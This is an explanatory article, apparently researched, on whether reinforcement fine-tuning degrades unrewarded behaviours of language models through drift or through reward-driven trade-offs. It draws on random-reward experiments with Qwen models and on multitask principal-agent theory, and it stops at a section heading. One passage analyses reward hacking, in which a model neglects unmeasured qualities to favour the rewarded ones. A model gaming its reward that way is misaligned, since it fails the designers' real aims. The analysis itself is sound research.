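# Random-reward training as a test of whether unrewarded behaviour degrades by drift or by trade-off

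## Why would rewarding one behaviour change another?

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to write text. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other skills where a computer program can check the result. When the program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

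The reward depends only on the features of a response that the scoring rule measures. Other features go unrewarded, such as the response's language, length and layout, and whether these match what the user asked for. These features often change during training, sometimes for the worse. One explanation, from economics, is a trade-off in which the model moves some limited resource towards whatever earns reward. Another is drift, in which training changes the model's behaviour whether or not the reward carries any information. Since 2025 researchers have trained models on random rewards, and those experiments offer a way to tell the two explanations apart.

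### How the training works

Most of the relevant experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The algorithm picks a prompt, for example a mathematics problem.
2. The model writes a group of responses to that prompt. A model in this setting is a *policy*, a probability distribution over possible responses, so repeated sampling gives different answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.
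3. The scoring rule gives each response a reward.
4. The algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how the response did against the rest of its group.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. The next round samples from the changed model.

For response *i* with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

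Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the deviations are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared deviation is 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that divides by three instead of four when computing the variance gives ±0.87, with the same signs.) With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

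If all four responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every deviation from the mean is zero, so the model learns only from prompts with mixed rewards.

*DeepSeekMath* also applies the same advantage to every token in a response (tokens are the word fragments a model writes one at a time), because the reward arrives only at the end. When a correct solution uses bullet points, training therefore reinforces the bullet points along with the algebra. If bullet points are equally common among right and wrong answers, the increases and decreases in their use should roughly cancel over many groups. If they are more common among right answers, the model will use them more, even though the reward does not depend on them.

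Many training recipes penalise a model for moving away from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions. This only partly protects unrewarded behaviour. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the algorithm computes the penalty on the current task's prompts, so it does not guarantee that behaviour outside that task stays the same. The paper also notes that recent reasoning recipes often weaken or drop the penalty.

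### A model that improved at mathematics and got worse at instructions

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems with extra instructions, such as answering entirely in lowercase, using no commas, or giving exactly three bullet points. A program checks whether each response follows the instructions. The researchers then trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen models on mathematics problems using GRPO, rewarding correct final answers.

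Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on mathematics rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, but the share of MathIF prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 15.95% to 10.48% (from 67 prompts to 44). The training reward did not depend on whether the model followed instructions about lowercase letters or bullet points, so the fall needs an explanation.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen2.5-7B failed most of the instructions both before and after training. The three other models that Fu and colleagues trained in the same way passed only two, four and eight fewer prompts out of 420 after training. Scores of this size have a standard error of one to two percentage points from sampling noise alone, so only the Qwen2.5-7B result is reasonably distinguishable from chance.

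Other experiments do not show a uniform decline. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, also trained models on mathematics alone and tested them on IFEval, a benchmark of general prompts with checkable instructions. Qwen3-8B-Base became 6.5 percentage points more likely to comply in a single attempt, but the share of prompts with at least one compliant response in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. Training had pushed prompts towards either consistent success or consistent failure.

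Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears in both studies. Its score fell slightly on MathIF and rose by 7.9 points on IFEval. The studies used different training data, and MathIF attaches its instructions to mathematics problems while IFEval does not. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that GRPO on mathematics data had little effect on instruction following and general knowledge. An explanation therefore has to account for changes in unrewarded behaviour in either direction, because whether it gets worse depends on the model, the training data and the measure.

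### Reallocation, interference and drift

**Reallocation** is a change in an unrewarded behaviour that happens because a scarce resource moves to a rewarded one. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalised this idea in 1991. For a language model, the resource might be the length of the response, or the attention the model gives to different parts of its input.

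Fu and colleagues read their results as a trade-off of this kind, and have some evidence for it. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising the cap on response length from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens increased average mathematics accuracy from 28.73% to 39.82% and cut full compliance with instructions from 19.05% to 14.29%. They suggest that long reasoning separates the instruction from the final answer and weakens the model's attention to the instruction. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, the larger Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

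These numbers are what one would expect if the two behaviours compete for something, but they do not show that the reward caused the competition. Any training that happened to lengthen responses could harm instruction following in the same way.

**Interference** is change in an unrewarded behaviour because an informative update for another task alters parameters that both tasks use. It can happen even when no resource is scarce. Machine-learning researchers have long studied a severe form called catastrophic forgetting, which Phan and colleagues describe as a model getting worse at previously acquired skills when it adapts to new data. When they trained a vision-language model on reasoning rewards alone, its performance on a perception task dropped by 7%. When they mixed general data back in and adjusted the weight of each objective during training, the model kept its general abilities and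 reasoned at least as well as the reasoning-only model. This counts somewhat against scarcity in this instance, because if perception and reasoning had drawn on one fixed resource, preserving perception should have weakened reasoning.

In a more specific example, Wei and colleagues trained models in the opposite direction, rewarding them for following instructions and then giving them mathematics problems. The models increasingly opened with a direct answer instead of a step-by-step derivation, and they became less likely to find a correct solution within a given number of attempts. Experiments that controlled the opening showed that it affected the chance of success. The models had apparently carried a habit from one task to another, where it did harm. This looks more like interference than reallocation, since the models could still open with a step-by-step derivation but had become less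 likely to do so.

**Drift** has several meanings. In probability theory, the drift of a random process is its mean trend, the part that remains after averaging out the noise. In genetics, it means nearly the opposite, the random wandering of gene frequencies in a finite population. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for systematic departures from the original model, whatever their cause.

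Here drift means change in behaviour that training produces although the reward does not favour it. As a rival to reallocation and interference, it is the change that would occur even if the reward carried no information about the responses. It has a systematic part, which goes in the same direction in every run, and a random part, which differs from run to run. If Dₛ is the drift in some behaviour during run *s*, then

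Dₛ = m + eₛ,

where m is the average over many runs and eₛ is the amount by which run *s* departs from that average. The probability theorist's drift is m and the geneticist's is eₛ. One run yields only their sum. This limits what single experiments can show: Wei and colleagues, for instance, made one training run for each configuration, so their figures cannot reveal how much another run would have differed.

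### Replacing the reward with a coin toss

The three explanations require different things of the reward. Reallocation can happen only if the reward favours one behaviour over another. Interference can happen only if the reward carries information about some task, so that the model learns something that can affect other behaviour. Drift needs neither condition. The explanations can therefore be tested by replacing the reward with a coin toss while keeping the model, prompts and algorithm the same. If behaviour still changes, the change cannot come from the reward favouring one task over another, because a coin toss is equally likely to reward any response.

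*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward as one that is independent of both the prompt and the response, and equals 1 or 0 with probability one half each. It proves that the resulting advantages are symmetric around zero, as the example above illustrates. The coin is as likely to give 0, 1, 1, 0 as 1, 0, 0, 1, and swapping the ones and zeros reverses the sign of every advantage. Each response therefore has an expected advantage of zero, whether it is right or wrong, tidy or untidy.

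A model can still change when the expected advantage is zero. Suppose the two responses that received a reward of 1 happened to be the two that obeyed a formatting instruction. The update then makes obedience more likely, purely by chance. The next group may have the opposite effect, but the updates need not cancel within one run, since each one changes the model that generates the next responses. This is a source of random drift. Systematic drift requires some asymmetry in the training procedure, and one candidate is clipping, a rule that limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in an update.

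*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the effect of training depends on whether rewards vary. When every response earned 0, the model did not change, as the advantage formula implies. When a coin toss decided the reward for each response, one Qwen model's mathematics score rose by 21.4 percentage points.

Suppose that rewarding correct mathematics answers lowers instruction following, which is not rewarded, by five points. If coin-toss training on the same problems also lowers it by about five points in repeated runs, then a loss of that size can arise without reallocation towards mathematics. If coin-toss training leaves instruction following unchanged, drift is a poor explanation and the information in the reward probably mattered. The comparison would not show whether that information acted through reallocation or interference, because a coin toss removes the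 conditions for both.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward runs as diagnostic controls for reinforcement learning research in general. A spurious reward is one with little, no or negative correlation with correctness. Most kinds are unsuitable for this test because they depend on what the model wrote.

A format reward goes to any response that puts something in the final-answer box, whether or not the answer is correct. It still gives the model consistent information about layout, so in a study of formatting it would directly reward part of the behaviour that was supposed to go unrewarded.

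An incorrect-label reward is given when a response matches a particular wrong answer. To get these labels, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem, took the most common answer, and kept the problems where that answer was wrong. They suggest two ways a model could still learn something useful from this reward. First, many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is largely sound. Second, a response can match a label only if the checker can extract an answer from it, so the reward acts partly like a format reward.

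*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds an inverted reward, which gives 1 for incorrect solutions and 0 for correct ones. This carries as much information as the ordinary reward but with the sign reversed, so a group that would have had advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1 gets −1, +1, +1, −1. A model trained on it could shift effort away from correct solutions, or acquire habits that interfere with other tasks. Of these rewards, only the random one rules out both possibilities, so only random-reward runs can isolate drift.

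## What does multitask incentive theory predict when reward is random?

Multitask incentive theory began as an explanation of why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could pay for measured output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argued that paying for the easily measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. The argument depends on a condition about the worker's costs, and it is unclear whether anything in a language model meets that condition.

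### A worker with two tasks

The model has an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent). The worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). In the paper's main illustration, task 1 is teaching basic skills, which standardised tests measure, and task 2 is teaching higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The employer can therefore pay only for task 1. The wage is

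w = α₁x₁ + β, where x₁ = t₁ + ε₁.

Here α₁ is the pay per unit of measured output, ε₁ is measurement error with a mean of zero, and β is a fixed salary.

Workers in this model do some work even without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers want to teach some higher-order thinking anyway, and that people may enjoy work up to a limit. A simple way to represent this is to give the worker a private benefit of b per unit of effort on each task and deduct it from the cost, as the paper does for employees' personal business. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk for the moment, the worker maximises

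α₁t₁ + β + b(t₁ + t₂) − C(t₁, t₂).

At the best choice, a little more effort on either task adds as much benefit as cost. If C₁ and C₂ are the marginal costs of effort on the two tasks, the first-order conditions are

α₁ + b = C₁(t₁, t₂)

b = C₂(t₁, t₂).

The pay rate α₁ does not appear in the condition for task 2, so it can affect task 2 only if working on task 1 changes the marginal cost of working on task 2. Let C₁₂ stand for that effect, and let C₁₁ and C₂₂ stand for how fast each task's marginal cost rises with its own effort. Differentiating both conditions with respect to α₁ and solving gives

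dt₂/dα₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

The denominator is positive because the cost function is strictly convex, so the sign depends only on C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, work on one task makes work on the other more costly. The tasks are then *substitutes*, and paying for task 1 lowers effort on task 2. If C₁₂ is zero, effort on task 2 doesn't change. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are *complements*, and paying for task 1 raises effort on task 2.

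For a worked example, let b = 1 and

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁t₂,

so that C₁₂ = k. The first-order conditions become 1 + α₁ = t₁ + k·t₂ and 1 = t₂ + k·t₁, and their solution is

t₁ = (1 + α₁ − k) / (1 − k²)

t₂ = (1 − k(1 + α₁)) / (1 − k²).

With k = 0.5 and no pay, effort on each task is 0.5/0.75, or 0.667. Paying 0.5 per unit of task 1 raises t₁ to 1.333 and lowers t₂ to 0.333.

| Link between tasks | Efforts (t₁, t₂) with no pay | Efforts (t₁, t₂) with pay of 0.5 per unit of task 1 |
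|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.667, 0.667 | 1.333, 0.333 |
| k = 0 (no link) | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1 |
| k = −0.5 (complements) | 2, 2 | 2.667, 2.333 |

When the tasks are substitutes, a sensible employer pays less for task 1 than it is worth. If each unit of either task is worth 1 to the employer, the worker does not mind risk, and k = 0.5, the paper's formula gives a best pay rate of 0.5 for task 1. If task 2 were worth 2 per unit, the best rate would be zero.

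When k = 0.5, total effort in this example rises from 1.333 to 1.667, so the worker is not dividing a fixed stock of effort. For most of the paper, however, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that cost depends only on total effort, and they note that this guarantees some reallocation whenever pay for one task goes up. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and careful. Any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to give no attention to courtesy and care, so the best contract is a fixed fee.

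### When pay is a coin toss

Suppose the worker receives a bonus z that depends on a coin toss and not on output. The worker's payoff is z + b(t₁ + t₂) − C(t₁, t₂). Because z adds the same amount to the payoff from every choice of effort, the best choice is the one the worker would make without pay. With k = 0.5, that is 0.667 on each task. The other rows of the table also return to their unpaid levels, so the theory predicts no reallocation whether the tasks are substitutes, complements or neither.

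A worker who dislikes risk values the coin toss at less than its average payment. Under the paper's utility function, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, a toss that pays 1 or 0 is worth about 0.38 to the worker instead of 0.5. This loss of 0.12 is the same at every level of effort, so it might lead the worker to turn down the job, but it does not change how hard the worker tries.

Random pay has a different effect from noisy pay. If the employer pays 0.5 per unit on a very inaccurate measure of task 1, one more unit of effort still raises expected pay by 0.5, and the efforts on the two tasks remain 1.333 and 0.333. If the employer instead bases pay on the measure a randomly chosen half of the time and on an unrelated draw the other half, the expected pay rate falls to 0.25 and the efforts become 1 and 0.5. The shift of effort toward task 1 shrinks in proportion to how often pay depends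 on the measure, and disappears when pay never depends on it.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker on a fixed wage whose dislike of the work depends only on total effort is indifferent to how they divide the effort they give without extra pay, so they follow the employer's wishes. The theory then gives no incentive reason for the division to change. But the worker's own preferences don't keep it the same either, so it could still change for other reasons.

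The theory also assumes a worker who knows how the pay scheme works, whereas GRPO computes advantages from whichever rewards happen to come up. Such a worker should behave the same whether pay is constant or decided by a coin toss, yet Shao and colleagues found that coin-toss rewards changed their model but constant zero rewards did not. If behaviour changes under random rewards, the cause must lie in how training responds to noise, which the theory does not cover.

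### Scarcity in the principal-agent papers on AI

A language model does not get tired, so anyone who applies the theory to one needs something to replace the cost of effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, were among those who applied the multitask argument to AI by analogy. They acknowledge that human workers have their own preferences, while an AI system's designer sets its goal, but a conflict can still arise because the stated reward may differ from what the designer wants. In their example, it is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers, so it may be better to weaken the reward for speed. This is plausible because giving way takes time. But the paper specifies no cost function, and without one the general argument cannot establish whether rewarding one behaviour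 will harm another, help it or leave it unchanged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, specify a constraint on the world that the system acts on. People value every attribute of that world, but the system's reward covers only some of them. A function C(s), which increases with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. Once this limit binds, more of one attribute means less of another. In their example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of the squares of these four values cannot exceed 100, which represents users' finite attention and limited screen space.

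Suppose that each attribute starts at 5 and cannot go below zero. A recommender rewarded only for revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two attributes. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value to people falls from 20 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if optimisation settles on a final state, every unrewarded attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could score higher by trading away a little more of that attribute.

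The scarcity in this example comes from limited screen space, which lies outside the AI system. It has no clear counterpart when a language model solves mathematics problems and a program checks the answers. The theorem also requires a score that strictly increases with the rewarded attributes, which rules out a random reward. With a random reward, every possible state has the same expected score, and the system has no preferences of its own to keep it where it started, so this model does not predict zero change.

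Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI more directly. In their version an output has several qualities, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The AI model divides effort between the qualities, up to a total budget B, and each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. The resulting behaviour maximises a weighted sum of the qualities. The weight on quality *i* is

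λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation measures it, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here wᵢ is how much the designer values the quality, rᵢ is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward, rather than the designer's real aims, drives behaviour.

Suppose two qualities are worth 1 each, the reward puts a weight of 1 on the measured one, λ = 0.5, the effort budget is 1, and quality equals the square root of effort. The resulting weights are 1 on the measured quality and 0.5 on the unmeasured one. Effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the measured quality gets 0.8 and the unmeasured one gets 0.2. The designer would have wanted 0.5 each. Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than the designer would want, and gets strictly less when all qualities respond to effort in the same way.

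The original calculation assumes that rᵢ is positive, which excludes a random reward, but it is easy to extend. A random reward puts no weight on any quality, so rᵢ = 0, both weights become 0.5 and effort returns to 0.5 each. Effort is again not reallocated.

The trade-off in this model comes entirely from the budget, which Wang and Huang take as an axiom because all inference uses finite computation. But a finite resource creates a trade-off only if it runs out and both qualities need it. Writing in lowercase, for example, takes no more computation than writing normally. Wang and Huang defend their setup as an "as if" description of behaviour. They suggest testing whether a model's use of tokens under different budgets and prices is consistent with a single objective, but leave such experiments to future work.

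Their claim that a measured quality gets too little effort if its reward weight is below its true worth also appears to be wrong. In the example above, lowering the reward weight from 1 to 0.8 gives weights of 0.9 and 0.5, and the measured quality still gets 0.76 of the budget, well above half. With only two qualities and a fixed budget, the measured one must gain whatever the unmeasured one loses.

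Other recent papers study real costs that do not arise in training. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses contracts for AI agents whose bills depend on computational effort. It derives the pay rate at which an agent's best choice switches from one underlying language model to another. Computation is a cost of running an agent, but reinforcement fine-tuning does not penalise a model for it unless the developer includes it in the reward.

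*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which a model could either keep a reward for itself or pay a stated fee to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid 98.9% of the time when the fee was 0.15 and 4.4% of the time when it was 0.40. In a simpler version with fixed partners, Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, although it had worked out the payoffs correctly. Some models therefore respond roughly as the theory predicts when the rules of a game state a cost, but this is not evidence that training on mathematics creates such a cost.

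Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use a framework without effort cost, in which the designer does not know what an AI agent wants or can do. The agent receives its own payoff from an action plus a reward from the designer. If the reward is the same for every action, the agent's preferred action does not change. The prediction of no change under random reward therefore does not depend on scarcity. It applies to any agent that chooses by comparing expected payoffs and has a definite preference to begin with.

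### What might be scarce inside a language model?

The most concrete candidate is response length, since training runs usually cap the number of tokens. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) includes a similar budget, which represents the computation a model may use to answer. In their framework, a larger budget scales up the outputs a designer can obtain but does not change the available mixes. In Wang and Huang's model, a larger budget increases effort on every quality that receives any.

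Fu and colleagues found that compliance with instructions fell when they raised the token cap. If mathematics had been crowding out the instructions for lack of tokens, compliance should have risen. The difference was 20 prompts out of 420 in one small model, so this is only weak evidence against tokens being the scarce resource.

Fu and colleagues suspected weakened attention instead. Attention does have a fixed total, because each attention operation in a transformer, the architecture behind these models, assigns the available tokens weights that add up to 1. The average weight per token therefore falls as the text gets longer, but the model can still concentrate weight on a few important tokens, so a longer text does not have to weaken its attention to the instruction.

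Probability is scarce because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so making one response more likely makes the others less likely in total. But two features of a response need not compete in this way. A response can be both correct and entirely in lowercase, so both features could reach 100%. Competition is unavoidable only between features that exclude each other, such as answering wholly in English and answering wholly in Chinese. Even then, we can't infer the cause of the trade-off from the trade-off itself, because the probabilities add up to 1 after both random and informative updates.

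Parameter capacity is harder to assess. A model's parameters are finite, and capacity is scarce if no setting of them can fully support both skills. This might happen when the skills require incompatible values of the same parameters, but none of these principal-agent papers measures whether it does. Phan and colleagues preserved their model's general abilities without weakening its reasoning, which suggests that it had enough capacity for both. Interference can also damage a skill when capacity is plentiful. Varying the reward on a second task could help distinguish a capacity limit from interference.

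The closest match to Holmstrom and Milgrom's cost function is a KL penalty. Training with such a penalty maximises

expected reward − τ × KL(trained model ‖ original model),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Staying with the original model costs nothing, and any departure from it costs something. If the reward is independent of the response, every model has the same expected reward, so the original model is the best choice. The original model's behaviour corresponds to the worker's unpaid level of effort. Without the penalty, all models are equally good under a random reward, as all states were for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system.

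If the reward does depend on correctness, and training can set the probability of each response freely, the best model is the original with the probability of every correct response multiplied by the same factor and all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1. If the original model is right half the time and the factor is 4, the share of correct responses rises from 50% to 80%. The effect on an unrewarded behaviour, such as following a formatting instruction, depends on how that behaviour was associated with correctness in the original model.

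| Compliance among correct responses | Compliance among incorrect responses | Overall compliance before training | Overall compliance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 24% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 20% | 30% | 36% |

These outcomes match the substitutes, unlinked tasks and complements of the worked example. In the top row, however, compliance falls because training favours correct responses, which were less likely to comply before training, and not because a resource has run short. A limit on KL divergence does restrict how much the model can change, so two rewarded behaviours could compete for that allowance. An unrewarded behaviour that stays as it was uses none of it, and in this calculation a tighter limit would bring compliance closer to its original 30%.

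## What happened when models were trained on random or incorrect rewards?

In the multitask model, a worker paid by coin toss divides effort as if there were no pay. Shao and colleagues trained language models on coin-toss rewards, and some of them changed a great deal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba specialised for mathematics, scored much higher on a standard mathematics test. It also began to write Python code in nearly all its answers, although no reward in that run depended on code. The shift towards Python matters more for the question of drift, because it is a large change in an unrewarded behaviour under a reward that carries no information.

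The study first appeared in June 2025. Shao and colleagues revised it in February 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it that year. The revised abstract repeats the main accuracy gains and the rise in code use, but the more detailed breakdowns come from the 2025 version.

### Five rewards and their effect on accuracy

The researchers trained with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems with answers. At each training step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and the algorithm made eight updates from those 1,024 responses. The researchers left out the KL penalty, so the training objective did not penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

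Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 before training. It was then trained separately with each of five rewards, for 300 steps each time, and tested on the same problems.

| Reward | Which responses earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Those with the correct final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
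| Incorrect label | Those that match that most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with something in the final-answer box | 13.8 |

A score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so all five gains are too large to be noise in the test. But the incorrect-label run differed from the others in its training problems as well as its reward, because it used only problems that the original model usually got wrong.

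The order of the bottom two rows depends on when the scores are taken. After 150 steps, the format reward had raised accuracy by 22.0 points and the random reward by 15.6. By step 300, the format run had lost some of its gain while the random run had kept improving. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an account by the co-author Nathan Lambert, lists gains of 19.8 points for format and 15.8 for random. The final scores therefore don't establish that a random reward works better than a format reward.

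Results on harder problems were less even. AIME is an American high-school contest with 30 questions a year. On the 2024 questions, accuracy rose by 15.3 points with ground truth, 10.3 with format, and 10.2 with both incorrect labels and random rewards. On the 2025 questions, which the contest's organisers wrote after the model's training data ended, ground truth kept a clear advantage and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions were further from what the model had learned in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* instead attributes the gains on older tests to recalled benchmark answers. (The 2025 version of the study also gives gains for AMC, another contest, but the text repeats the MATH-500 figures, apparently by mistake.)

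### Changing the odds of a reward

The 21.4-point gain came from a fair coin. Shao and colleagues repeated the training with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0.001 and 0.

With a probability of 0, the rewards never varied and there was no KL penalty, so the gradient was zero and the model did not change. A probability of 1 should have the same effect.

All four non-zero reward probabilities eventually raised MATH-500 accuracy by 15 to 20 points. Accuracy fluctuated before it rose, and how long this lasted depended on the probability. The paper describes the final accuracy as comparable to that from training on correct answers, which is generous because training on correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points.

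The run with a probability of 0.001 is the most surprising. The chance that a group of 16 responses contains even one reward is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.016,

so on average only one of the 64 problems in each step produced any learning signal. In such a group the one lucky response gets an advantage of about +3.87 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. Over 250 steps, this run would have learned from roughly 250 groups of responses, while the fair-coin run learned from nearly all of its 16,000. The model still reached a similar level of accuracy.

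When rewards are random, responses without a reward are just as likely to contain code as those with one, as Shao and colleagues point out in slides for a talk on the study. If ten responses in a group of 16 use code and eight of the 16 are rewarded at random, training makes about five of the ten more likely and about five less likely. The fact that most rewarded responses contain code therefore doesn't explain why random rewards spread its use.

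Something else must therefore determine the direction of the change. The 2026 version attributes it to clipping, but Chen and colleagues dispute this. Whatever the cause, improvement at four different probabilities is some evidence that the drift is partly systematic, since purely random drift could just as easily have made some of those runs worse.

### The shift to Python

Shao and colleagues use the term *code reasoning* for answers in which the model writes a program as part of its working. They counted any response that contained the word "python" as code reasoning. The model could not run code, so it also had to make up the program's output.

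For example, to find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short program and then generated the program's output as text, without running it. The output, 10.816653826391969, was right to the last digit, and the model went on to give the correct answer, 3√13. But when it had to convert 999 to base six, it wrote a suitable program and gave the output as 4323 instead of 4343.

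The model's habit of using code depends on how a problem is worded. It kept using code when the researchers changed the number in the base-six problem, but it answered in ordinary language when they reworded three versions of the problem as a question about counting objects. The researchers suspect that the model's pretraining data contained many mathematics problems with solutions in code.

Before training, 60.9% of the model's answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. (One table in the 2025 version gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Using code more often could therefore raise the model's accuracy even if it learned no new mathematics.

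Under the majority-vote, format and incorrect-label rewards, the share of responses containing code rose from 65% to around 90% within 15 steps. Under the random reward, it rose more gradually and reached as much as 95.6%. Under the ground-truth reward, it also rose sharply at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

By step 150, code appeared in 82.0% of answers in the random run and 47.4% in the ground-truth run. Judged from the ground-truth run alone, training on correct answers cut the use of code by 17.6 points. Compared with the random run, the difference is 34.6 points. The size of the gap could differ in another pair of runs, but an unrewarded behaviour can clearly move one way under random reward and the other way under an informative one.

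To see where the accuracy gains came from, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. The 2025 version misprints some group sizes for the random run, so the sizes below are the ones that fit its percentages and totals.

| Style before → after training | Random: problems | Random: change in correct answers | Ground truth: problems | Ground truth: change in correct answers |
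|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | −9 | 165 | +14 |
| Code → language | 57 | +7 | 160 | +32 |
| Language → code | 142 | +64 | 72 | +36 |
| Language → language | 33 | +16 | 103 | +62 |
| All | 500 | +78 | 500 | +144 |

Under random reward, 82% of the net gain came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code. Under ground-truth reward that share was 25%, and the largest part of the gain came from problems the model answered in ordinary language both before and after training. Random-reward training seems mainly to have made the model use code more often. It does not seem to have made the model better at reasoning in code, since the model got slightly fewer answers right on the problems where it used code both before and after training.

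This analysis cannot establish that the switch to code caused the gains. The groups depend on what the model did after training, and something else might have made it both more accurate and more likely to use code. The model also improved from 15 to 31 correct answers on the 33 problems where it never used code, so at least some of the gain came from something else.

### Does writing code cause the gains?

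Shao and colleagues tested this without any training by forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 36.2% to 60.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They also trained models by rewarding any response that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps the 7B model was using code in more than 99% of its answers, and the Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much accuracy as they had from the forced opening. Using code more often is therefore enough to produce a large accuracy gain in these models.

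Discouraging code gave mixed results. In these runs, a response earned a reward only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word "python".

- With the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved.
- With incorrect labels, it improved as much as before on MATH-500 but less on AMC and AIME.
- With ground truth, it still improved.

So code appears to be necessary for the gain from the format reward but not for the other two.

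The 2025 version reports no run of this kind for random rewards, the case that matters most here. The same method would not have worked, because a coin toss that can reward only responses without Python favours those responses, so the reward is no longer random. A better test would prevent the model from writing Python during training and still reward every response by an unmodified coin toss.

A rough calculation suggests that code accounts for only part of the random-reward gain. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, a rise in code use from 65% to 95.6% would have increased overall accuracy by

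(0.956 − 0.65) × (60.9 − 28.0) ≈ 10 points,

or about half of the 21.4 points that the model gained. The estimate assumes that the problems that switched to code were about as hard as those that already used it, which may not be true.

Reduced repetition may explain some of the remaining improvement. Qwen2.5-Math models are more likely than Llama and OLMo models to get stuck repeating themselves, and answers with code often avoid this. When Shao and colleagues rewarded every response that did not repeat any string more than ten times, the Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while other models improved little or got worse.

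The starting score of 49.4%, measured with Qwen's default prompt, was also unusually easy to improve. When the researchers put Latin placeholder text before each problem instead, accuracy rose to 68.8% without any training. This 19.4-point gain is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards, and it cannot reflect new mathematical ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in this and similar papers. A low starting score would make the accuracy gains less impressive, but it would not explain why the model began using so much more code.

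### Why incorrect labels may still teach something

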